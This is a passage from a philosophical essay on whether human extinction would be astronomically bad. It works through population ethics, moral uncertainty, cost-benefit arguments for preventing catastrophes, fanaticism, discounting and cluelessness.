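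McMahan thinks his own view has problems too. His paper ends with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction will be weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, we'll have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. The number of possible future people makes the dilemma a little less severe. A weak reason to create one person, multiplied by 10^16 people, could still be a very strong reason to prevent extinction, while a couple's own interests could outweigh the weak reason to have one child. But this works only if the weak reasons add up across people, which the average and variable value views deny.

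### What if we don't know which view is right?

All these views have implications that are hard to accept, so it would be rash to be certain of any of them. One response is to calculate expected value across moral theories, using our confidence in each theory as its probability. Someone who gives the total view a 1 percent chance of being true, and otherwise thinks that unborn people don't matter, would put the loss of the future at 1 percent of 10^17 units, or 10^15. That is still 25,000 times the loss from the 8 billion early deaths.

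Greaves and Ord use this method to argue that when the population is large, we should act roughly as if the total view or a critical-level view were true, even if we find the average view much more plausible. As Mogensen explains their argument, one more life changes the average less as the population grows, while its contribution to the total stays the same.

Suppose that someone is 99 percent confident in the average view and 1 percent confident in the total view. She can add a person with a life worth 4 units to a population that averages 5. The total goes up by 4, and the average falls by 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of people already there. Let her treat a fall of one unit in the average as being as bad as a loss of a million units from the total. Adding the person is then worth

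0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × 1,000,000 ÷ (*N* + 1),

which is negative in a small population but positive once there are more than about 25 million people. If she cared a thousand times more about the average, the turning point would come at 25 billion. Whatever exchange rate she chooses, there is a population above which the 1 percent decides.

But the exchange rate has to stay the same as the population grows, and nobody knows how to compare a unit of average wellbeing with a unit of total wellbeing. Mogensen describes a rival method, defended by MacAskill and colleagues, which scales incomparable theories so that each has equal influence on the choice at hand. With only two options, the difference in value between them is then the same size on every theory. Someone who is 60 percent confident in a theory on which the empty world is slightly better, and 40 percent confident in the total view, would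 choose the empty world, however many people the future could contain. That seems too insensitive, since it gives a theory's smallest differences in value the same weight as its largest. But if we reject this method, we have to defend some other exchange rate.

Greaves and Ord's argument also doesn't favor the total view over critical-level views, because both add up lives in the same way. If we give the total view probability *p* and otherwise accept a view with critical level *c*, we should act roughly as if the critical level were (1 − *p*) × *c*. In the example where *c* is 12 and future lives have a welfare of 10, equal confidence in the two views gives a level of 6, so the future is worth having. With 90 percent confidence in the critical-level view, the level rises to 10.8 and the empty world is better. Mogensen knows of no plausible additive view with a critical level below zero that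 could offset this, so uncertainty makes the future look worse than it does on the total view alone.

Other theories have stakes that grow even faster than total wellbeing. Some egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself. One way to measure it is to add up the differences in wellbeing between every pair of people. Among 10^16 people there are about 5 × 10^31 pairs. If the average difference were one unit, inequality would come to 5 × 10^31 units, compared with 10^17 units of wellbeing. Unless a unit of inequality mattered far less than a unit of wellbeing, someone who gave this theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true would have to prefer the empty world. Other measures of inequality avoid this result, as does counting each pair of equals as a positive good. Still, a theory that hardly anyone believes can easily dominate the calculation, and whether the calculation favours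 the empty world depends on which theories one includes.

Finally, Greaves and Ord's calculation requires a number from every theory for the difference in value between the two worlds, and greedy neutrality doesn't provide one. It implies that neither world is better and that they aren't equally good, so the difference between them isn't zero, and there is no other number to multiply by one's confidence in the theory. People who are unsure between the total view and this kind of neutrality can still decide to give the total view some weight, but they can't get that weight from the calculation.

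## Is extinction bad for reasons other than the future lives it prevents?

Someone who thinks unborn people don't matter still has a strong reason to fear extinction, since almost anything that caused it would kill about 8 billion people. A 0.1 percent chance of that amounts to 8 million expected deaths, more than six times the number who die on the world's roads each year.

Many people feel that extinction would be terrible for more than these deaths. As Mogensen points out, billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly and before their time. But if humanity survives, others will outlive them. Several philosophers have tried to explain why that matters without relying on the happiness of people not yet born.

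### The deaths of people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the danger to people alive today justifies far more spending on prevention than governments now approve. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, which values a safety measure by what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Suppose a measure reduces that risk by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, and each would pay $700 for it. The measure saves one life in expectation and is worth $7 million. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million per life, with a range starting at about $7 million.

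Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which for 330 million people comes to

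330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 lives.

At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefits come only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the value to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth about $517 billion to them alone. With the main value of a life, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

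The argument is weakest in its estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment rather than a derivation. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the benefit is about $412 billion, which leaves less room for error.

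Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one partly because they think the longtermist one would justify too much. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for even a tiny reduction in the risk, and voters wouldn't accept that for long. The government might, for example, build sealed underground colonies and pay researchers to stay out of risky fields, cutting pensions and medical care to pay for both.

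They also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much. It would already include the most effective measures, and each further measure would have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 1 percent. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point, but halving the other one afterwards removes only a quarter of a point.

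The policy would leave out *refuges*, large shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save too few people alive today to be worth the money as a safety measure. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

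Concern for people alive now can also change which dangers take priority. On the estimates Shulman and Thornley take from Ord, a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that destroys humanity's potential. Someone counting only present deaths would care about any full-scale nuclear war, whether or not it destroyed that potential.

### Projects that need successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew you would live to a normal age, but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Although the asteroid would not shorten your life, Scheffler expects that most of us would be deeply distressed and that much of what we do would seem pointless. A scientist working on a cancer treatment still decades away, for example, would have little reason to continue. Many things we care about make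 sense only if other people will be there to carry them on.

Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Knutzen (2023) explains in *Unfinished Business* that, on Scheffler's view, we're attached to a way of life with its own history and culture, not just to a biological species. Extinction would destroy that way of life.

The philosopher Toby Handfield argues, in the abstract of a paper on how our species should end, that the main reasons to prolong it will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he expects these to eventually favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants may then have to choose between what they owe to each other and what would be best impartially.

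Humanity will die out at some point, so whatever we do, some generation will have no successors. Lenman (2002) concludes in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when this happens. He accepts that it's reasonable to want successors who will think about us and our work, but regards this as a local and personal concern.

Lenman is right that postponing extinction only passes this kind of loss on to a later generation. But people who care about their own work and their own grandchildren have good reason not to want theirs to be the last generation. Most of their projects require humanity to last only a few more generations. A cancer researcher's work depends on there being patients in thirty years, whether or not anyone is alive in a million years.

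The loss also can't be much greater than the value of the lives it spoils. Suppose that having no successors halved the value of the remaining lives of 8 billion people. That would be as bad as 4 billion early deaths, which is terrible but on the same scale as the deaths extinction would cause.

### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that the reason to prevent extinction is that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it's valuable for its own sake. Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. If we value such things properly, we'll want them to survive. The owner of a great painting should protect it from fire, but has no duty to fill the house with more paintings. Similarly, we can have a reason to keep humanity going without a reason to create as many happy people as possible.

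According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Scheffler similarly claims in his later work that, apart from our attachments, the value of humanity gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions where people can flourish.

Humanity's final value gives us a reason to agree with Parfit that the step from near-extinction to extinction is greater than the step from peace to near-extinction. Humanity would survive a war that left 80 million people alive, but not one that killed them too. This difference doesn't depend on how many descendants the survivors would have had.

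But we don't know how great the difference is. In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, Frick says he takes no stand on how strong these reasons are, or on exactly what they are reasons to do. He first wants to establish that such reasons exist.

It's also unclear what we would be preserving. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, observes that people often build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. She thinks few of them, when pressed, would say humanity is simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporation, which is distinct from its members. The definition affects what counts as a loss. If what we value in humanity is love, art and understanding, another species might preserve them after we were gone, and they might be lost even if humans survived.

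### Unfinished work and past sacrifices

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness people would enjoy is a reason to create them. But he wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because the story included "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". Knutzen develops this remark into a theory.

Some shared projects have a goal that people can get closer to over time. Science, for example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen thinks art has no such goal, so it makes sense to want it to continue but not to want it finished. He calls the value of completing a worthwhile project, or getting closer to completing it, *progress-value*. People who won't live to see the result can still share in this value, like the first runners in a relay race that lasts several lifetimes.

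To separate progress from welfare, Knutzen supposes that scientific discoveries make nobody better off. He still finds it meaningful that people will one day unify the physical forces or learn how common intelligent life is in the universe. He doesn't think justice works the same way. Future people's need for food is a reason to feed them if they exist, but not to make sure that they exist.

Knutzen worries that such progress might be pointless if it isn't good for anyone. He imagines people holding up a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, though nobody will ever see it from there and the people taking part get nothing out of it. This would clearly be a waste of time. He replies that science is organised around something worth having, and that people can find meaning in contributing to it. That seems a fair answer, but we accept it more easily because we imagine scientists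 who enjoy learning things. If nobody cared about the discoveries, it would be much harder to see why they were worth making.

Progress-value is also limited, because this reason to avoid extinction would disappear if humanity finished its important projects or could make no more progress on them. Knutzen accepts this because he offers the theory as only one part of the explanation. He also allows that welfare might almost always outweigh progress.

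Many people have made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the long-term future of the species. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we would wrong these people by letting humanity die out, because their sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future people exist and have lives worth living. Kaczmarek and Beard's case doesn't rest entirely on this argument, since their earlier paper raises an objection about the claims of possible people against both Frick and Finneron-Burns.

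Knutzen is sceptical that we have such obligations to the dead. Even if we do, many past sacrifices have already been worthwhile. The workers who died building railways and sewers have benefited several generations, and extinction tomorrow wouldn't undo those benefits. The argument is stronger for people who made sacrifices specifically for the distant future, but there have been far fewer of them. We might also doubt that they would want us to make great sacrifices just so that theirs weren't for nothing.

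### Do these values conflict with people's welfare?

Fanciullo groups Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard as defenders of *additional value views*, which hold that humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people. He argues that nobody can say in a principled way how the two kinds of value trade off.

Fanciullo starts with a future in which everyone's life is just barely worth living, which seems better than extinction. He then considers a future in which everyone's life is just barely *not* worth living, and assumes his opponents would call it worse than extinction. We can get from the first future to the second by changing one life at a time. At some point along the way, the future must stop being better than extinction, and Fanciullo asks where that point is.

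Suppose there are 10^16 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and that humanity's survival is worth an additional *V*. If *b* of the lives are bad, the future is worth

*V* + 10^16 − 2*b*.

Without any additional value, the future is better than extinction as long as fewer than half its lives are bad. If the additional value, *V*, is a trillion, the future can contain another 500 billion bad lives before it becomes no better than extinction. If *V* is two trillion, that number rises to one trillion. Fanciullo sees no reason to choose one figure for *V* over another.

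Defenders might reply that some comparisons are imprecise. Fanciullo uses Parfit's example of Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. Perhaps a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones is likewise neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. But if a future containing only bad lives is definitely worse, the comparison must stop being imprecise at some point. Fanciullo thinks any choice of that point would be arbitrary too.

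This argument is weaker than it looks. Something may have value even if we cannot say how much. People who care only about welfare also face difficult trade-offs, such as how many contented lives would make up for one life of agony. Fanciullo's example avoids this problem because each good life exactly cancels one bad life. Still, he shows that these philosophers have said very little about how large the additional value is.

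Defenders could also say that humanity's survival has additional value only if people's lives are good enough overall. Frick seems to think something like this, since he wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not merely endure in grim conditions. In 2024 Fanciullo objected that such a value would be tiny, because it could affect the choice between survival and extinction only when good and bad lives balanced exactly.

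In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he is more sympathetic. He distinguishes *outright value views*, where the additional value is always present, from *conditional value views*, where it depends on something else, and finds that many conditional views escape the recent objections. Suppose the additional value, *V*, is a trillion but counts only if total welfare is zero or more. A future with a total welfare of +2 is then worth a trillion and two, while one with −2 is worth only −2. The additional value therefore never makes a miserable future better than extinction, but it can make a decent future much more important to protect.

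Oddly, this version implies that making one life slightly worse could eliminate a trillion units of value. We could avoid this sudden drop by letting the additional value rise gradually with the share of people who live well. Either way, the size of *V* remains unspecified.

On another alternative to the utilitarian view, survival matters because it continues *rational activity*. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, argues that this view faces versions of the objections to utilitarianism and has more trouble answering them. For example, Clifton gives a counterpart to Narveson's point about happy people: we have reason to make existing people rational, but not to create new rational people. Dystopias also seem to be a problem for this view. The guards and prisoners of a permanent police state would still plan and reason, but that hardly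 makes their future worth protecting.

### Could any of these losses be astronomical?

The table compares the losses and how long humanity would have to survive to avoid them.

| What extinction would take away | What limits the loss | How long humanity would have to last |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the lives of people alive now | About 8 billion early deaths | Until these people die of other causes |
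| The point of projects that need successors | The value of present people's lives and work | A few generations for most projects |
| Humanity's final value | Not the number of future people, but nobody has given a figure | Indefinitely |
| The completion of shared projects | The value of finishing them | Until they are finished, or no more progress is possible |
| The point of past sacrifices | How much people gave up, and how much of it has already paid off | Unclear |

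Every loss in the table gives some reason to think extinction very bad, but none of them increases with the number of future people. Each would be just as great whether extinction prevented 10^16 future lives on Earth or 10^24 across the galaxy. Nobody can rule out that humanity's final value is itself astronomical, but the comparison with paintings and cultures doesn't support this, because we would sacrifice only a limited number of lives to save even the greatest painting or culture.

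Final value could also become astronomical by adding up over time. If each year of humanity's existence were worth as much as a million lives, a billion years would be worth 10^15 lives. But this argument depends on how long humanity is likely to last, so it still needs a claim about the distant future. And a culture that lasts for 2,000 years isn't obviously twice as valuable as one that lasts for 1,000.

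For fairly large reductions in risk, it makes little practical difference whether the loss is astronomical. At $7 million per life, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth $56 billion worldwide just to protect people alive now. If the other reasons made extinction ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive now, it would be worth $560 billion. With the same tenfold multiplier, a reduction of one in a billion would be worth $560 million. Someone who also counted 10^16 future lives equally would value that smaller reduction at about $70 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

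The case for protecting people alive now also doesn't depend on the danger passing. Even if the risk were the same in every decade, Shulman and Thornley's programme would be worth its cost this decade, because most of the benefits would go to people already alive. But a similar programme would be just as worthwhile in any later decade with the same population, risk and costs. The deaths of people alive now can therefore make prevention urgent, but they don't make our time more important than any other equally dangerous time.

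## Should a small chance of preventing a vast loss outweigh other aims?

A donor, a researcher or even a government can usually reduce the probability of extinction only slightly. Even someone who accepts that extinction would be astronomically bad has to decide how much to give up for such a small reduction, and how to compare it with benefits that are nearly certain.

### Bostrom's calculation

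In his 2013 paper, Bostrom answers by using expected value. He starts with the lowest of his population estimates, the 10^16 people who could live on Earth, and supposes that somebody lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10^-6 × 10^-2, or one in 100 million. The expected benefit is

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives.

So this minute reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain.

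Bostrom then repeats the calculation with his estimate of 10^52 lives, most of them digital. He gives this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives, and considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20. He says this reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which would be 10^20 lives. In the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader reports being unable to reproduce this figure. The correct result is 10^50 × 10^-20, or 10^30 lives, so Bostrom's figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, and correcting it strengthens his point.

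The case for a large programme doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If only one in a hundred of the catastrophes it prevented would have ended in extinction, it would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. That would save an expected 10^11 future lives, at about $4 each. Even the most effective health charities spend thousands of dollars per life saved.

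### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If we should always maximise expected value, and value has no upper limit, then we should give up any certain benefit for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Philosophers call this *fanaticism* or *recklessness*. Many people take it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is surprisingly hard to avoid.

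"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a case in which you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 99.9 percent. The gain seems well worth the small risk, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21. You will almost certainly die that night, although every trade looked like a good one.

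Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome implications. A *reckless* theory requires giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain. A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Any other theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

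The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. If the world is already close to that limit, nothing we do can improve it much. The importance of helping people here would then depend on what has happened in places we can never affect. If remote galaxies had contained enough happy lives long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value.

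An upper limit also leads to strange preferences between gambles. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life would take you almost to the limit. In one gamble, you get those years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. In the other, you get 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. A timid theory can favour the first gamble, because the extra second counts for more than all the extra years.

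Timid theories also recommend long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the upper limit, and further benefits hardly count. On a timid theory, it might therefore be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone if it is false.

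Recklessness also has drawbacks. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life to any certain finite one must also prefer the same tiny chance of living for ever to any certain finite life. This leads to something like Pascal's wager, in which any chance of heaven outweighs every earthly good. Similarly, any chance of bringing about infinitely many good lives would outweigh Bostrom's 10^52. We would then have to compare every project's chance of producing an infinite payoff before his calculation could guide us in practice.

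In 2022, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to choose a safe option now while knowing that she would prefer the risky one whatever she learned about the distant past, which her choice can't affect. That is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't show that estimates of one-in-a-trillion chances are reliable.

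The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a less formal answer in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is a sensible reaction to the devil's tickets, but it leaves open how to recognize when decision theory has failed. A one-in-100,000 reduction in extinction risk is small, but governments and insurers already deal with probabilities of that size.

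### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result of applying it depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose you have a 50 percent chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. If you treated the probability of each one as zero, the chance of ten more years would be worth nothing.

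To avoid this problem, Beckstead and Thomas consider a rule that ignores only the unusually good and bad ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But any threshold produces a sharp jump. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

Such a rule also might not affect Bostrom's first calculation. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10 percent and a project lowers it by one in 100 million. Extinction and survival both still have substantial probabilities. Only the chance that the project makes the difference between them is tiny, so a rule to ignore unlikely *outcomes* gives us no reason to ignore the project.

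We could instead ignore small chances that our own actions will make a difference, but that makes cooperation difficult. If 1,000 donors could jointly pay for a programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each donor's share would lower it by one in a million. If they all ignored probabilities below one in 100,000, none of them would contribute, even though they might all agree that the whole programme was worth its cost.

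Ignoring unlikely outcomes matters more for estimates of how large the future might be. Ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of settling the galaxy, for example, could lower the expected number of future lives from 10^18 to 10^15. The expected value of preventing extinction would then be a thousand times smaller, but still astronomical.

### Does wellbeing count for less if it comes later?

A discount rate reduces the value of later benefits. At 1 percent a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for 1 ÷ 1.01^1000, or about one twenty-thousandth, of a life today. An endless series of equal yearly benefits is worth only

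1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 100

years of those benefits.

Discounting the value of future lives by 1 percent a year would be enough to defeat the astronomical value thesis. Bostrom's 10^16 lives, spread evenly over a billion years, come to 10 million lives a year. At that discount rate, they are worth a billion lives today, which is less than the 8 billion people whom extinction would kill. Lowering the risk by one in 100 million would then save the equivalent of 10 future lives, along with 80 present ones. Settling the galaxy would add little to this total, because a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 1/10^43 as much as a life today.

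Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, and the mathematician Frank Ramsey separated two of them in work he published in 1928. His approach leads to the formula

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*,

where *r* is the discount rate for goods and services, *g* is the rate of economic growth, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If *g* is 2 percent, *η* is 1 and *δ* is zero, the discount rate is 2 percent. This part of the formula reflects the fact that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Only *δ*, the *pure time preference*, makes the same amount of happiness or pain count for less because it comes later. Ramsey called that practice "ethically indefensible".

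Most philosophers agree with him, because suffering doesn't seem to matter less when it happens later. Suppose a government can bury some waste cheaply, which will kill 20,000 people in 1,000 years, or dispose of it in a way that protects them but kills one worker today. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, burying it is slightly better. If the 20,000 victims were alive today in a distant country, hardly anyone would accept burying it.

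Philosophers usually grant that time is connected with things that do matter, such as wealth and uncertainty. The economist Nicholas Stern used a *δ* of 0.1 percent a year solely because humanity might die out before the benefits arrive. At that rate, there's about a 37 percent chance that anyone will be alive in 1,000 years. An expected value calculation should include the probability of extinction anyway, but that probability doesn't make future people's wellbeing less important if they do exist.

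### Beard and Kaczmarek's defence of discounting

In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024), Beard and Kaczmarek defend discounting future wellbeing without claiming that it is worth less in itself. They compare such discounting to a parent's concern for her own child. She can have reason to care more about that child without believing the child's life is more valuable than a stranger's.

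Beard and Kaczmarek base their argument on the fact that we can affect the future but not the past. In one example, an accident has trapped miners in two shafts, and people can crawl from shaft A to shaft B but not back. You are in A and can rescue one person. Beard and Kaczmarek think you should be more concerned about people in A, because only miners in A can help them, while miners in either shaft can help people in B. Similarly, only people alive now can help the present generation, but later people can also help one another. If we all gave everyone equal concern, future people would receive more care in total.

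They also appeal to fairness. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the first generation can make and that gives a small benefit to every later generation. Without discounting, these endless benefits would justify almost any sacrifice by the first generation. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the people who have to make the sacrifice. Beard and Kaczmarek agree that people shouldn't have to carry an unlimited burden just because they came first and can help most efficiently.

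This is a good reason to limit what morality can demand of us, but we could limit the sacrifice directly without making future wellbeing count for less. The mineshaft argument also assumes that people in B will help one another. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge that the case is difficult if we are confident that future people won't help, and leave their answer for later work.

They think that a pure time preference weakens the case for reducing existential risk only slightly. They argue that it mainly reduces our obligation to make small improvements to the far future, so ensuring that humanity has a future becomes more important relative to those improvements. But they don't calculate how much the case weakens, and at a constant discount rate of 1 percent, 10^16 lives count only as much as a billion.

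Their own argument suggests a better reason to make an exception for extinction. We can leave some problems to future people because they will be able to solve them. Nobody will be able to undo extinction, so if it threatens us now, we can't leave it to anyone else.

### Can small benefits to many people be added up?

Bostrom also assumes in his calculation that a tiny chance of helping each of 10^16 people adds up to an enormous benefit. The philosopher Marina Moreno questions this in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). She starts with John Taurek's case, in which six people need a drug to survive. Five need a fifth of the supply each, but the sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek asked *for whom* it would be better if the five survived. It would be better for each of them and worse for David, but no single person gains five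 lives. Moreno favours the philosopher Weyma Lübbe's solution, which is to toss a coin so that all six have a 50 percent chance of surviving.

Greaves and MacAskill object that any plausible theory must explain why special rules apply when millions of lives are at stake. Moreno replies that people who don't yet know which group they will be in could all agree to save the larger one, since this would improve each person's chances. But she points out that people alive now could not make this agreement with future generations, because they already know they would lose out.

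On her view, we should look for the individuals with the strongest claims to help. Since most people will probably live in the future, the worst-off person probably will too. But a claim becomes weaker if our help is unlikely to make any difference to that person. To show how such probabilities matter, Moreno compares two ways of giving each of 1,000 people a one-in-1,000 chance of being saved:

- The 1,000 people are on a ship, and we can make it slightly less likely to sink. We will probably save nobody, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that we save everyone.
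- The 1,000 people have a fatal disease, and a drug gives each of them a separate one-in-1,000 chance of recovery. The chance that at least one of them recovers is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

The expected number of lives saved is one in both cases. Moreno thinks we have more reason to help the patients, because we are much more likely to meet at least one person's claim. Preventing extinction is like saving the ship, since it affects all future people together. She therefore tentatively concludes that people who reject aggregation should focus on the present and the next few centuries, unless they have a good enough chance of preventing extinction.

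Her view would also weaken the case for protecting people alive now. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers each American's risk of death by about one in 1,800, which gives each of them a much weaker individual claim than a patient who will certainly die without treatment. But most people would find it hard to accept a coin toss between saving one person and saving a billion. Someone could avoid the coin toss by adding up only harms of similar seriousness. Billions of deaths would then outweigh one death, but whether never being born is a similar harm to dying would remain an open question.

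### Can anyone tell what will help?

Lenman argued in 2000 that we have no idea what most of our actions will lead to in the long run, a problem known as *cluelessness*. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a woman's life, and one of her distant descendants is Hitler. Actions that affect who is born can have enormous consequences that nobody could have predicted.

Our ignorance of an action's long-run effects seems harmless in some cases. If I help someone across the road, the delay might change who is born centuries later, but I have no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future hero. Greaves thinks we can treat such possibilities as cancelling out. She is more worried about cases where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may change a country's population and economic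 growth, each of which could have good or bad consequences for centuries.

Extinction is unusual because we know one of its long-run effects: there will be no more people. It's harder to know which actions make it less likely. Research on dangerous pathogens can help people develop vaccines, but it can also help someone make a weapon. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a slightly larger chance of causing it, its expected value is hugely negative. The larger the future, the more this small difference matters. To apply Bostrom's second calculation, we would therefore have to know that a project lowers the risk by 10^-20 rather than raising it by the same amount, and no evidence could show that.

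We don't know the long-run effects of spending the money on malaria either, so cluelessness isn't a reason to spend it there instead. Moreno notes that cluelessness is also a problem for her own theory, because finding the strongest claims across all of time may be even harder than estimating total consequences. The best response is to favour projects where we have direct evidence about how they affect the risk, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons on high alert, and to be wary of estimates that change sign when we slightly alter one assumption.

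### Will our influence last?

Even if we prevent extinction this century, humanity might die out in the next one, and our efforts would have delayed it only briefly. If we fail, another intelligent species might evolve and create much of the value we would have created. Tarsney's models include both kinds of event, after which it no longer matters what we did.

In a simple version, such an event has the same probability *p* every year, so our influence lasts 1 ÷ *p* years on average. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that is 1,000 years. At 100 million lives a year, preventing extinction would be worth about 10^11 lives, far fewer than 10^16. If humanity instead spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the number of places it can settle grows with the cube of time. The expected value of preventing extinction is then proportional to 1 ÷ *p*⁴, so halving *p* makes it 16 times as large.

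We don't know what *p* is, and the most optimistic estimates can dominate the calculation. Suppose I'm 99 percent confident that *p* is 1 percent, and 1 percent confident that it is one in a million. My influence would last

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099

years in expectation, and about 99 percent of that comes from the possibility I consider very unlikely. A small credence that the danger will soon pass can have the same effect.

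Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future holds up well if we simply maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views about the world, that case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. So the claim that our influence fades over time doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument, but it makes the dispute about fanaticism harder to avoid.

### Present harms

In a column republished by Common Dreams (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer warns about what people might do if they believed that we live at the hinge of history. He agrees with Torres that this belief can make every problem except extinction look tiny, and can seem to justify almost anything that improves our chances of survival. Marx's vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin an excuse for their crimes, and the Nazis used the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich" similarly. Singer doesn't suggest that anyone who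 now defends the hinge idea would tolerate atrocities, but he adds that Marx never imagined what a regime would do in his name.

Bostrom's arithmetic shows why the warning is reasonable. If lowering the risk by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives, then a policy that did so by killing a million people would appear to do far more good than harm. People who care about the far future can reject such a policy because they think it violates the victims' rights, but respect for rights has to come from outside the calculation. They can also point out that atrocities cause conflict, which may make extinction more likely, and that people who commit them for the sake of a glorious future have a terrible record of predicting it.

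Singer advises us to prefer ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now and in the near future. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve humanity's prospects as almost anything else, and is worthwhile even if our time isn't special. He gives no evidence for the first claim, and measures aimed directly at pandemics or nuclear war seem more likely to prevent extinction. Many of these would also help people in the near term. Vaccines and early warning of new diseases, for example, would save lives in ordinary outbreaks.

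## Do irreversibility and lost lives make this century special?

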